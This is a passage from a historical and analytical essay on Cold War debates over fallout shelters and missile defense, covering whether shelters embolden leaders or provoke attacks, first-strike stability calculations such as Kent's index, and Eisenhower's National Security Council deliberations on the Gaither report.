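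Both claims require citizens to believe in the shelters, and people surveyed in early 1963 did expect them to help. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) found that 35 percent of residents in nine northeastern towns gave their neighbors at least an even chance of surviving an attack, but 71 percent did so if the neighbors were in fallout shelters. Whether shelters led to the neglect of diplomacy is much harder to test, because nobody can count the negotiations that a more frightened public would have demanded.

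Supporters replied that shelters were a form of insurance, and that buying fire insurance does not cause a fire. Time, reporting on the debate early in 1962, called cheap fallout shelters "modest insurance." The comparison works for a family, which has no say over whether war breaks out. It works less well for a government, because its own decisions help to bring about the event it is insuring against. Insurers have long worried about owners who take less care of a building once it is covered. The Soviet Union could also react to American shelters, whereas a fire cannot react to an insurance policy.

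Hagan accepted part of the insurance argument. In the last part of his article, he wrote that he would not try to talk anyone out of building a shelter, since it might save a lucky person far from a target. He objected to shelters as national policy. He still refused to build one himself, partly because he thought private choices like his would encourage others and help shape that policy.

The critics may also have been wrong to expect the public to become complacent. The shelter campaign made people think about nuclear war, and some of them objected. New York had already jailed people who refused to take part in air-raid drills, Waskow wrote. In *There is Still Time, Brother* (1960), published in the Village Voice before that May's drill, the pacifist David McReynolds wrote that everyone knew "we would not survive." The professors' letter was also a response to the campaign. These examples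 don't show how the wider public reacted, but they do show that a shelter program can produce protest as well as complacency.

### How Moscow might respond

Critics expected the Soviet Union to cancel out the shelters' protection. Hagan reasoned that a hostile government wants to get its way by threatening to kill Americans, not to kill them for its own sake, so if shelters weaken the threat, it will build weapons that restore it. Waskow thought this would be easy. The Soviets had just shown they could raise a bomb's power from 10 or 20 megatons to 50, whereas fallout shelters for every American would cost about $20 billion by the Holifield subcommittee's estimate and might be obsolete in five years. An enemy could also time some missiles to arrive two weeks after the first attack, as people were leaving their shelters.

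Piel's example was fire. By his figures, a 50-megaton bomb would have a blast radius of about 13 miles but could start fires up to 50 miles away. Exploding it high enough to start those fires would also reduce the fallout. People might therefore burn or suffocate in backyard shelters while waiting for fallout that never came. Schwartz agreed with Piel about this danger but considered it a minor part of the question.

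This would make war more likely only if the Soviets attacked sooner than they otherwise would, and the critics gave two reasons why they might.

Evacuation was the clearer case of civil defense provoking an attack. Waskow expected that if the Soviets seized West Berlin and the United States began emptying its cities before issuing an ultimatum, Moscow would attack at once. The Soviets would see from the crowded roads that an American strike was coming, and people in cars would be easier to kill than people in basements. This argument has little force against shelters built in peacetime.

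The professors' broader reason does apply to peacetime shelters. They thought the program would show Moscow that Americans expected a war, and that this was more likely to provoke an early attack than to deter one. Time dismissed the worry about "shelter rattling" on the ground that shelters could save lives, but shelters that save lives could still provoke an attack.

Supporters also argued that shelters would help if war came by accident. Hagan replied that shelters could turn an accident into a war, citing a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when American early-warning radar picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The Canadian air marshal in charge of North American air defense that day asked where the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York, so an attack seemed very unlikely. Hagan wrote that the same signals would have looked more convincing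 if Khrushchev had been in a blast shelter.

The incident is good evidence that officers interpret doubtful signals in light of what the other side seems to be doing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of building shelters, because the air marshal wanted to know where one man was, and an empty shelter would not have helped him. The incident best supports Hagan's argument for cases where people have already gone into shelters, or started to leave the cities, when a false alarm comes.

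The Soviet government responded publicly with contempt. Time reported that Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky called shelters "coffins and tombs prepared in advance." If he meant it, he did not see American shelters as a threat to the Soviet deterrent. But he was speaking for effect, in an interview full of threats, and his government was training its citizens in civil defense.

### Can a useless shelter make anyone bolder?

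Many of the same critics said that shelters would save hardly anyone. Waskow estimated that, with or without shelters, no Americans would be alive a year after a nuclear war. If so, it is hard to see how shelters could tempt a president to risk war. They also could not undermine Waskow's stable deterrent, which depended on civilians remaining hostages, because the Soviet threat would be as strong as before.

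The two claims are consistent if people overrate the shelters. Waskow wrote that even if civil defense could not prevent national destruction, a widespread belief in it among citizens and officials "might force some future administration into a more belligerent stance." The professors likewise blamed the false sense of security rather than the shelters themselves, and they allowed that shelters good enough to ensure survival might deter an attack.

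Several public claims could have led people to overestimate how well shelters would protect them. In September 1961 Life magazine promoted shelters by claiming that 97 percent of Americans could survive. Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, put the figure at 90 to 95 percent with proper protection, but eight physicists at the University of Iowa objected that he was assuming a particular and not very probable kind of attack. The government's booklet *Fallout Protection* (1961) claimed independent scientific support. It based its calculations on 5-megaton bombs, and most knowledgeable people thought its advice far too optimistic, according to Time.

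Much depends on who believes that shelters would save people. A president has access to the casualty estimates and is less likely than a reader of Life magazine to overestimate the protection. Hagan doubted that Kennedy, whom he described as a family man who knew how few people could reach shelter, would order an attack over East German misbehavior. Yet he also warned that shelters would make Americans "less hesitant" to press the button. Both statements can be true if the warning was about someone other than Kennedy, such as a later president or an officer with a few minutes to judge a radar signal, but Hagan did not say so.

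A president who doubted that shelters worked might still come under pressure from citizens who believed in them. Soviet leaders could be alarmed even if they did not think shelters worked, as long as they thought Americans did. Hagan's case relied on this, since he argued that the appearance of protection mattered more for making threats than people's actual chances of survival.

If leaders, citizens and the Soviets all knew that shelters were useless, and knew that the others knew it, shelters would embolden nobody. They would waste money, and could alarm Moscow only as a sign that Washington was thinking about war. The more critics persuaded people that shelters did not work, the less dangerous shelters became, which weakened the critics' own case against building them. Telling the truth about shelters was therefore another way to reduce the danger, and it seems to have had some effect.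 *Fallout Shelters*, a set of reading notes on the period, reports that *Life* abandoned its 97 percent claim within four months and said only that shelters would "somewhat increase the chances of survival."

The critics could also have dropped the claim that shelters were useless. In his section on weapons effects, Hagan himself wrote that a good fallout shelter could cut radiation exposure by a factor of up to a thousand, although a 20-megaton bomb would destroy basement shelters six miles away. A shelter that would be useless in Boston could still protect people in rural Vermont. Shelters that protect some people could embolden even a leader who judged their value correctly. But the critics would then have had to weigh the lives that shelters would save against the added risk of war.

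Hagan came close to doing this when he supposed that shelters might reduce casualties by 30 to 50 percent while making an attack more likely. Supporters gave figures near the top of that range or well above it. According to Time's *The Sheltered Life*, fallout shelters might cut deaths from an attack on 150 cities from 160 million to 85 million, and adding blast shelters might cut them to 25 million. The table shows how much the chance of war would have to rise, in relative terms, to cancel each benefit. The 5 percent case is a hypothetical shelter program that barely works.

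| Estimate | Reduction in losses if war comes | Rise in the chance of war that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 5% |
| Hagan, low | 30% | 43% |
| Time, fallout shelters | 47% | 88% |
| Hagan, high | 50% | 100% |
| Time, with blast shelters | 84% | 540% |

A 43 percent rise would take a 10 percent chance of war to a little over 14 percent. In the last row, if the chance of war was already above about 16 percent, no increase in that chance could cancel the benefit of shelters, because even a certain war with shelters would kill fewer people than the expected toll without them. These figures assume that the Soviets would not enlarge their attack, though Waskow expected that they would.

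The table also shows why it helped the critics' case to argue that shelters worked badly. If shelters save very few people, even a slight increase in the risk of war outweighs the benefit. Hagan's case against a national program depended on how much more likely an attack would become, but he did not estimate this.

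## The case that missile defense rewards whoever strikes first

The main argument against missile defense is easier to quantify than the argument against shelters. A defense too weak to cope with a full attack might still cope with the depleted, uncoordinated retaliation of a country that has just suffered a first strike. It would then be worth more to a country that attacks first than to one that waits, and if both countries had such a defense, both would have a reason to strike first.

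Critics thought missile defense would undo American efforts to reduce the advantage of striking first, which was already a worry with bombers and missiles. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin opened a 1961 book by writing that the most mischievous feature of modern strategic weapons was the enormous advantage they might give to whichever side started a war, as Schelling recalled in a foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). American planners tried to reduce that advantage by keeping some bombers in the air, scattering missiles in hardened silos and sending others to sea. McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were making their own forces harder to destroy, since they would consider attacking only if they feared an American attack.

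### From Garwin and Bethe to the critics of SDI

The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe wrote the best-known scientific critique of the American missile defense system of the 1960s, "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems," in the March 1968 issue of Scientific American. They argued mainly that the "light" defense of American cities against China, which McNamara had recently announced, would not work. An attacker could send cheap decoys along with the warheads, scatter metal strips to confuse the radar, or blind it by exploding a warhead at high altitude.

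If decoys will defeat the interceptors, missile defense may be wasteful, but it gives nobody who knows this any more reason to strike first. Some countermeasures depend on timing, however, and could defeat a defense in a first strike but fail in retaliation. An explosion meant to blind the radar, for example, has to come shortly before the other warheads arrive. A government planning a first strike has time to arrange this, but one whose command posts have just been hit may not manage it.

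By the 1980s, a standard objection to SDI was that missile defenses would work better against a weakened retaliation than against a full first strike. President Reagan acknowledged part of this objection in the 1983 speech that proposed the program, saying that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. In a discussion printed as *Star Wars* (1986), the SDI critic John Pike repeated a saying of the time: "A leaking umbrella is more effective against a drizzle than a downpour." Another participant, Dennis Wrong, asked whether Pike meant that retaliation would kill only 20 million people, compared with 150 million in a first strike. "Ten to twenty million tops, depending on the breaks," Pike answered. He was joking about war planners, not giving an estimate; the line comes from the general in the film *Dr. Strangelove* who urges the president to launch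 a first strike.

The political scientist Charles Glaser extended the criticism to defenses far better than most scientists thought possible. In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad," published in the journal International Security in 1984, he argued that two countries with nearly perfect defenses might be less secure than two countries with none. A few more or fewer warheads hardly matter when thousands can get through, but when almost none can, a small improvement in one side's missiles could expose the other side's cities, and both sides would race to make such improvements.

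### A worked example

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and the attacker's first strike destroys 80 percent of the victim's, leaving 200 for retaliation. Without defenses, 1,000 warheads hit the victim and 200 hit the attacker. If each country has interceptors that can stop 150 warheads, 850 hit the victim and 50 hit the attacker.

With or without the defenses, striking first spares a country 800 warheads. The argument therefore also has to assume that 200 warheads would ruin a society, while a leader might judge 50 to be bearable. This is plausible because the first warheads to arrive would hit the largest cities, and a country already hit by 850 would have little left for another 150 to destroy. If the assumption holds, the defenses let a country survive the war by striking first, which would otherwise only reduce its losses somewhat.

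The effect depends on how strong the defenses are. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 warheads that arrive destroy half of what is still standing.

| Warheads each defense can stop | Reach the country struck first | Destroyed there | Reach the country that strikes first | Destroyed there | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Over 99% | 200 | 75% | 25 points |
| 100 | 900 | Over 99% | 100 | 50% | 50 points |
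| 150 | 850 | Over 99% | 50 | 29% | 70 points |
| 200 | 800 | Over 99% | 0 | 0% | Over 99 points |
| 500 | 500 | 97% | 0 | 0% | 97 points |
| 800 | 200 | 75% | 0 | 0% | 75 points |
| 900 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 50 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | None |

The gain from striking first is greatest when the defense can stop 200 warheads, the number that survives a first strike. That is only a fifth of a full attack, so a defense can be most dangerous when it still offers little protection. Interceptors beyond that number help only the victim, because the attacker can already stop all the retaliation. The gain then falls slowly as defenses grow, and disappears only when neither country can hurt the other.

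The example's simplifications exaggerate the gain from striking first. An attacker cannot aim the same warhead at both a silo and a city, so the country struck first would lose less than the table shows. Its interceptors would also stop some of the warheads heading for its silos, leaving it more than 200 missiles with which to retaliate.

### How a small defense could stop a large retaliation

The example also assumes that a defense stops the same number of warheads in both cases. Fetter (1994) explained in *Strategic Defenses* why it might stop many more of the warheads launched in retaliation. After the Cold War, the first Bush administration narrowed SDI to smaller threats, such as a rogue Russian commander launching all the missiles on one submarine. Fetter considered a system of about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground, which was meant to stop 99 of 100 warheads in such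 an attack.

Interceptors in orbit are always moving, and only some are within reach of any one submarine. If missiles rise from bases all over Russia, the system can engage about six times as many during launch as it could if they all rose from a single spot. A country that has just been attacked would also struggle to fire all its missiles at once, and the delay would give more interceptors time to come into range. Fetter calculated that if the submarines in one patrol area took two to three times as long to fire as a single submarine, the defense could destroy four or five times as many missiles.

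The defender can also destroy more warheads by accepting a lower success rate against each one. Suppose the orbital and ground layers can each engage 100 warheads and destroy 90 percent of them. If 100 warheads are launched, the first layer destroys 90 and the second destroys nine of the remaining ten, or 99 in total. In a much larger attack, the two layers can engage different warheads and destroy 180. If each layer reaches 90 percent by firing three interceptors at every warhead, a single interceptor has about a 54 percent chance of success. Firing the same 600 interceptors at 600 different warheads would destroy about 320. A government trying to limit the damage from a war it had started might accept those odds, although they would be too low for protecting New York from a rogue commander.

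Fetter applied this to the smaller arsenals that Washington and Moscow planned for after the Cold War. If a Russian first strike caught American forces on peacetime alert, about 1,100 warheads would survive and only 130 would get through a similar Russian defense. Of the 830 Russian warheads that would survive an American first strike, fewer than 30 would get through the American defense. Those warheads could still kill 5 to 10 million Americans, but without the defense Russian retaliation could kill 60 to 100 million.

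The result changes if the attack comes during a crisis, when more submarines are at sea and some bombers are ready to take off. Russian retaliation could then kill 50 to 100 million Americans despite the defense, though bombers would deliver more than half of the explosive power. This case matters more because most analysts expected a nuclear war to begin in a crisis, and in this case a leader has little reason to attack. Fetter replied that governments do not always put their forces on alert. Khrushchev didn't during the Cuban missile crisis, presumably because he thought an alert would make war more likely. Military planners also tend to assume that their own weapons will do badly and the enemy's will do well.

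These figures hold only if each layer destroys 90 percent of the warheads it engages, a rate Fetter called highly ambitious. If decoys fooled the interceptors, the defense would be useless against a rogue submarine and would do far less to weaken retaliation.

### Measuring first-strike stability

During the SDI debate, several teams at RAND tried to measure the incentive to strike first. *Strategic defenses and first-strike stability* (Wilkening and Watman, 1986) examined how defenses would affect it. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, worked on a numerical index with Randall DeValk and David Thaler, which he explained in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

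Kent separated first-strike stability from crisis stability in general. Stress, bad information and mistaken ideas about the enemy's intentions can push a crisis out of control, and he did not think anyone could quantify them. First-strike stability covers only the pressure that comes from the forces and how they are deployed. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, the 1989 report in which Kent and Thaler presented the index, defines first-strike stability by how each superpower perceives the other's motives.

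The usual theory of deterrence compared the cost of attacking with the cost of staying at peace, which was zero. Kent thought a leader in a crisis would make a different comparison, between striking first and waiting. The expected cost of waiting is the cost of going second multiplied by the chance that the enemy attacks. Striking first therefore looks better when the chance of being attacked is higher than

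cost of going first ÷ cost of going second.

Kent defined the cost of a war to one side as

C = D(own) + λ × (1 − D(enemy)),

where D is the fraction destroyed of whatever a country values, including its people, war industry and leadership. The weight λ reflects how much a government minds leaving the enemy undamaged. Kent set it at 0.3, because he assumed that governments care more about their own losses. If each side loses 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

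To find the damage, Kent first calculated how many weapons each side would have left after one attacked the other's forces. The attacker starts with the easiest targets, such as submarines in port, then moves to missiles in silos. Kent then used a second curve to convert the remaining weapons into damage. He estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 percent of what Americans valued but only 55 percent of what the Soviets valued, because American assets were more concentrated.

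The index multiplies the two countries' ratios:

(C first ÷ C second) for the United States × (C first ÷ C second) for the Soviet Union.

An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first, and 0 means that at least one side could start a war without losing anything.

In the worked example, each country's ratio is 0.70 without defenses, and the index is 0.49. A leader would have to think the chance of being attacked was above 70 percent before striking first looked better. The ratio falls to 0.24 and the index to 0.06 with defenses that stop 150 warheads, and both are practically zero with defenses that stop 200. Stronger defenses eventually raise the index again, but it does not get back to 0.49 until they can stop about 987 of the 1,000 warheads. That figure depends on the assumed damage rule and on λ, but the recovery comes late under a wide range of assumptions.

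*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) first applied the method to offensive weapons alone. It found no undue instability in the existing American and Soviet forces, and found that the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than their number. Some of its conclusions surprised arms controllers. Cutting the number of missile submarines could make a first strike more attractive unless a larger share of the remaining boats stayed at sea. Putting forces on alert could make a crisis safer, since dispersed forces are harder to destroy. By the same logic, a country that cheated on a treaty by hiding extra missiles could improve stability, a finding that Kent's team chose not to emphasize.

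Kent and DeValk worked through a hypothetical case in which each side's interceptors could stop 3,800 warheads. In this case, the United States had 5,000 missile warheads, 3,000 of them at sea. The Soviet Union had 7,000, with 1,000 at sea. It also had many more warheads that were accurate enough to destroy silos.

| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads fired at enemy silos | 5,000 | 1,500 |
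| Warheads that get past the defense | 1,200 | 0 |
| Missile warheads the victim has left | 3,800 | 7,000 |
| Retaliating warheads that get through | 0 | 3,200 |

The defenses in this case are equal, but only the Soviet Union can escape missile retaliation, and only if it strikes first. Kent called this position conditional survival. It endangers both countries because the Soviets have a reason to attack and the Americans know it. The case leaves out bombers, and American bombers that escaped the attack could still have retaliated. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that effective bomber forces on both sides would be critical in any shift toward relying on defense.

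Kent and Thaler found that nationwide missile defense generally reduced first-strike stability when it competed with the other superpower's offensive weapons. They conceded that a low level of defense might stop accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries without reducing stability, but the first phase planned for SDI seemed to exceed that level. Fetter was more pessimistic, partly because he was considering smaller arsenals. He thought even a defense good enough to stop one submarine's missiles would harm stability too much.

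Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, thought the superpowers might reach a safe world of strong defenses without passing through a dangerous period. They thought this was less likely if the defenses were vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept adding silo-destroying weapons without protecting their own forces. The worked example shows why protecting those forces matters. If only 200 warheads survive a first strike, an attacker can escape retaliation entirely with a defense that can stop 200. If 800 survive, the defense has to stop at least 800, and the dangerous range is much narrower.

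Kent acknowledged that a high score on the index conflicts with limiting damage to one's own country and with extended deterrence. Making an American first strike believable, as Kahn wanted, would lower the index.

### Defending missiles and defending cities

Supporters of missile defense could reply that interceptors can protect the missiles that would retaliate, rather than cities. More of those missiles would then survive a first strike, so a country would gain less by launching one. In the worked example, suppose that defending the silos raises the number of surviving warheads from 200 to 500 and that neither country defends its cities. The country that strikes first would then lose 97 percent of what it has, up from 75 percent. This kind of defense makes a crisis safer even if both sides have it.

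Early in the debate, the MIT economist Jerome Rothenberg argued in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems* (1967) that defending missile silos would strengthen deterrence, but that defending cities could make a first strike more attractive, especially in combination with fallout shelters. He thought shelters went naturally with city interceptors. Without shelters, radiation from the interceptors' own nuclear warheads would cause heavy casualties, and an enemy could explode bombs outside the defended area and let the fallout drift in.

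Silos are also easier to defend than cities. The defender can let some warheads through as long as enough missiles survive, whereas a single warhead can destroy much of a city. Safeguard's task of protecting missile bases, which Brennan criticized, made sense on both grounds.

It can be hard for an adversary to tell whether a system is meant to protect missiles or cities. The short-range Sprint could protect only what was near it, but a battery of long-range Spartans placed to guard a missile field could also cover cities across several states. Interceptors in orbit make the purpose even harder to judge, because they attack missiles soon after launch, when the warheads' targets may not yet be clear. The Heritage Foundation's *A Timetable for Deploying A Strategic Defense* argued that the first SDI deployments would protect American ICBMs and leave Moscow less certain that a first strike would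 succeed. That is a good argument for defending silos, but the proposed first phase included interceptors in space, which could also be used against Soviet retaliation.

Rothenberg saw some benefits in city defense. A country whose missiles were reasonably secure and whose people had some protection could wait out a crisis and would have less need to strike first. Protection might also make the threat of retaliation more believable in the case Nitze later described, an attack limited to American nuclear forces.

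Rothenberg expected these benefits to be brief, because the Soviets could cancel them by adding offensive weapons, which were cheaper than defenses. If the advantage was only temporary, Soviet leaders might suspect that the United States intended to use it before it disappeared. He thought they might even attack first in desperation.

### Uncertainty and frightened leaders

Submarines and mobile missiles weaken the ragged-retaliation argument because an attacker cannot easily find them. If 800 of the 1,000 warheads in the worked example survive, a defense that stops 150 still lets 650 through, enough to destroy about 99 percent of the attacking country. The argument is strongest when many of a country's weapons sit in silos, in port or on runways, as they did in both superpowers, and when arms cuts have reduced the number that would survive.

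Supporters of SDI also stressed that an attacker could not know how well its interceptors would work, because no government can rehearse a nuclear war. In the worked example, an attacker counting on them to stop 150 warheads would lose 29 percent of its country if they worked and 75 percent if they failed completely. That gives the attacker a strong reason for caution, but the same uncertainty can frighten its rival, which has to plan for the possibility that the interceptors will work. The rival might respond by building more missiles, which would not in itself start a war. It might also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as its radars indicated an attack, in which case a false alarm could start one.

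Some advocates of missile defense blamed instability on the lack of defenses. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that when countries have only offensive weapons, fear can overwhelm calculation in a crisis and drive a leader to launch first. This can happen when missiles are vulnerable, but a country can address that vulnerability by protecting its missiles, without defending its cities.

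In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) makes a more recent case for defense. Peters argues that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three equals, the United States, Russia and China, because any two of them together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. Peters also warns that adversaries may think a largely undefended United States would be deterred from responding to a carefully aimed attack. Two attackers could indeed destroy more missiles than one and keep more in reserve. But Peters recommends building missile defenses together with new offensive strike options, and critics since the 1960s have considered that combination the most likely to make a rival fear a first strike.

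These calculations all assume a leader who compares the results of striking and waiting. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, raised the possibility that a leader might act out of desperation or fatalism. Kent's formula suggests that a leader's state of mind matters because the decision depends on how likely the leader thinks an enemy attack is. A leader certain that the enemy is about to attack will strike first even without defenses, because 75 percent destruction is better than 99 percent. A leader who thinks the chance of attack is 10 percent will wait, even with a defense that stops 150 warheads. In the worked example, that defense changes the decision only for a leader who puts the chance between 24 and 70 percent.

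For the first-strike argument to hold, the leader must also think that losing 29 percent of the country is much better than losing 75 percent. The blackmail argument depends on the same assumption, so someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to fear either a partial missile defense or a Soviet evacuation.

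## Eisenhower's rejection of mass shelters and what his advisers expected of them

Eisenhower's advisers argued over many of these claims in private almost four years before the professors wrote to Kennedy. They had to decide whether the government should back more than $20 billion worth of fallout shelters, and official note-takers summarized what each adviser expected the shelters to do. Most of the speakers had a department's interests to defend, but they were not speaking to the public, because the records were Top Secret.

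### The Gaither report

In April 1957 the National Security Council, where the president discusses defense and foreign policy with senior officials, ordered several studies related to a proposed federal shelter program. It assigned one to a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither, who stepped back in September because of ill health. More than ninety people worked on the study, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel presented its report on November 7, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published the text in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*.

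The panel's first priority was to protect the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, which a surprise attack might destroy on the ground, and to build more missiles. These measures would cost $19 billion over five years. A second group, which the panel rated somewhat lower, would cost another $25 billion and included better air defenses, a missile defense for cities and fallout shelters for the whole population. Shelters were the largest item. An appendix put them at about $25 billion alone, and Leo Hoegh, the civil defense director, later used a figure of $22.5 billion. The whole defense budget was then about $38 billion a year.

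In the panel's middle case, an attack of 2,500 megatons on a mix of military and civilian targets would leave about half of an unsheltered population as casualties. Fallout shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties. Blast shelters could reduce casualties to about 10 percent of the population for another $20 to $30 billion, but the panel wanted more research before anyone built them.

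The panel also expected shelters to strengthen deterrence by making the United States a less tempting target and by making it easier for the Soviets to believe that the United States would use its bombers. Like Kahn three years later, the panel thought threats on behalf of allies would be hard to believe while Americans were "wide open" to attack.

Another appendix, a timetable of the future balance of forces, predicted that in the 1960s retaliation could be "decisive" against a country that had attacked first without building fallout shelters at home. This implies that shelters would also protect an attacker, a point later critics could have used. The panel did not draw that conclusion in its case for American shelters.

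Eisenhower met the panel on November 4, three days before the formal presentation. According to the White House's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he ranked shelters "rather low" and thought the money would do more good elsewhere. He accepted that the Soviets would be less likely to attack if they knew Americans had shelters, and said this changed his view of the matter slightly. But he did not see how the country could survive as an organized society if it lost half its cities and industry. John McCloy, a banker on the panel's advisory group, told him that shelters would cost about $100 for each life they might save, but three days later McCloy told the council that he still had reservations about them.

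### Hoegh's eight reasons and the replies

The council debated shelters on January 16, 1958. In the National Security Council's record of the meeting, Hoegh, whose agency wanted to start the program, gave eight reasons for it:

1. The Soviets would see that Americans could survive an attack and were therefore ready to retaliate. This would strengthen deterrence and encourage the allies.
2. The added deterrence would strengthen American diplomats at the conference table. The CIA had reported that the Soviets were taking steps to shelter their people, and the United States should seize the lead.
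3. Shelters would cut casualties by 35 to 45 percent and might save 50 million people, which could decide whether the United States survived as a free nation.
4. If shelters were unsound, so were other preparations. Stockpiles, for example, are useful only if there are survivors.
5. People would demand protection as they learned more about nuclear war, and would have more confidence in a government that provided it.
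6. Only mass stops gamma rays, so there was no practical alternative.
7. Nine European countries had shelter programs, and NATO had criticized the United States for lacking one.
8. Shelters would cost about $125 a person, the price of a year's car insurance.

Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, weakened the second reason when he said that the American embassy in Moscow had found few visible signs of a Soviet shelter program and that earlier estimates might have exaggerated it. He thought one-sixth of the Soviet urban population had some kind of shelter, but called this a guess.

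Secretary of State John Foster Dulles led the opposition. He said the country would be better off with shelters if it could have them with a wave of the hand, but he objected to how building them would affect the public's mood. American policy depended on being able to devastate the Soviet Union in reply to an attack, and he doubted that the public could keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at the same time. He thought "burrowing into the ground" would damage the offensive one.

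Dulles also doubted that shelters would make American diplomats bolder. He thought many people in the cities would still be unprotected, which might produce a "peace-at-any-price mood." He also thought Americans would take the program as a sign that their government no longer trusted its ability to deter war, and this "would make us less bold." Hoegh and Dulles expected opposite effects, and neither offered evidence. Both valued boldness, and neither treated it as a danger.

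Dulles had made a stronger point at the November meeting. The National Security Council (1957) recorded him as saying that the Soviet Union made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950. The United States was then more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime. Hoegh's second reason and Kahn's theory both assume that a country with a stronger military position will do better in negotiations, and Dulles's point counts against that assumption.

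Admiral Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that if finished shelters would deter the Soviets, a big shelter program might provoke them to attack before it was finished. The Gaither panel had proposed spreading construction over about five years, which would have given the Soviets plenty of time to do so. Strauss meant to show that the deterrence argument could support either side, and he did not say how likely he thought such an attack was.

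The Soviets would have had to fear the shelters more than they feared American retaliation. At the time, they had some chance of escaping retaliation. According to the National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, only about a tenth of the American bomber force, 157 aircraft, could have taken off within the expected warning time. But the Defense Department planned to have a third of the force ready by the middle of 1959, which would have removed much of the temptation to attack, with or without shelters. The Soviets were also less well armed than Washington believed. The Joint Committee on Defense Production noted in its 1976 foreword that they probably had fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs when the panel reported.

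### Forty million dead or sixty million

Vice President Richard Nixon disagreed with both Hoegh and Dulles. He asked the council to suppose that a Soviet attack would kill 60 million Americans without shelters and 40 million with them. He said the United States would be finished in either case, and he doubted that the difference would do much to deter Moscow. Since resources were limited, he argued, the government should spend them on measures that might prevent an attack.

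Nixon was arguing against supporters of shelters, but his reasoning also counts against the critics' claim that shelters would make war more likely. By that reasoning, even shelters that saved 20 million people would change too little to make a president bolder or Moscow more afraid.

Eisenhower largely agreed. He said that casualties on Hoegh's scale would mean the complete destruction of the United States. The Americans could destroy the Soviet Union too, he said, which would leave "two wounded giants doing nothing," and nobody could rebuild civilization in a century or even two. When the council returned to the subject on March 27, he added that 30 million casualties in the first exchange would not be the limit, because a second attack might come just as people were leaving their shelters.

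Nixon's estimate of what shelters could save was reasonable. At the March meeting Hoegh presented the results of a simulated attack from the year before, in which "dirty" nuclear weapons caused 51.3 million casualties and "clean" ones, which produce little fallout, caused 30.4 million. The difference, about 21 million, is roughly the most casualties that fallout shelters could prevent.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the country could not survive 30 million deaths. In January Nixon had put the fatal number at 40 million. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* (1958) records that in March he compared 30 million deaths with 50 million and said there was no hope of surviving even 30 million. He conceded that the difference might matter to the 20 million people who would live. He did not say how he knew that 30 million deaths would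 end the country, and the Soviet recovery after 1945, which so impressed Kahn, was an obvious reason for doubt.

Eisenhower asked in January for a study of "the manageable proportions of disaster." The Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned for wartime emergencies, then proposed studying how much shelter and air defense the country would need to survive as a nation. Lay (1958), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, passed the proposal to the National Security Council for its March meeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the study too vague. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, called the question the heart of the problem but thought answering it would take years of enormous effort. The office agreed not to press for the study, so the council never examined the assumption that Nixon's view depended on.

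It did receive a study of what would happen to people after they left their shelters, based on a hypothetical attack in 1965 on a population of 192 million. Smith (1958), in *Memorandum from Smith (S/P) to John Foster Dulles*, summarized the results for the secretary of state: 27 million Americans would survive without shelters, and fallout shelters would save another 67 million. The survivors could rebuild if the government had stored food and fuel in the right places, though the new country might "bear little resemblance" to the old one. Smith thought the figures justified moving faster.

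Even with shelters, 98 million people would die in that attack, far more than Nixon thought the country could bear, so the study could leave unmoved a leader who asks only whether the United States will continue as an organized society. But shelters would more than triple the number of survivors, and it is hard to believe that no president would care about that. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, had said in January that nuclear war might come despite every effort to deter it, and that the question would then be whether Americans could survive and rebuild.

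The argument is also weaker for a smaller war. Killian pointed out that fallout shelters could protect people in a city if the Soviets attacked bomber bases outside it. The Gaither panel thought shelters might save 50 million lives in an attack aimed only at military targets. Eisenhower also said shelters might help if air defenses could first reduce the damage to a manageable level.

### The January decision

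Eisenhower worried about the allies as well as the scale of the destruction. Europeans had told him that a great American shelter program would guarantee neutralism in Europe. Dulles had said in November that if Americans built shelters and their allies could not, the United States could "write off" all its European allies. Hoegh's list of European programs did not impress Eisenhower, who thought those countries were building Second World War-style shelters. George Allen, the director of the U.S. Information Agency, said Europeans already suspected Americans of a "war psychosis," and that as a diplomat he would feel obliged to apologize for a vast shelter program. Eisenhower suggested that perhaps the NATO countries should build shelters first.

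Dulles then remarked that perhaps Washington and Moscow should make a disarmament agreement under which neither would build shelters. The record shows no reply. Such an agreement would have kept both populations equally exposed, as later supporters of mutual vulnerability wanted, but Dulles had based his case on public morale, the alliance and the danger of losing money for foreign economic aid, not on the stability of deterrence. An agreement would have removed the worry that the Soviets were getting ahead, but it would have been hard to verify, since the CIA could not say how many shelters the Soviets already had.

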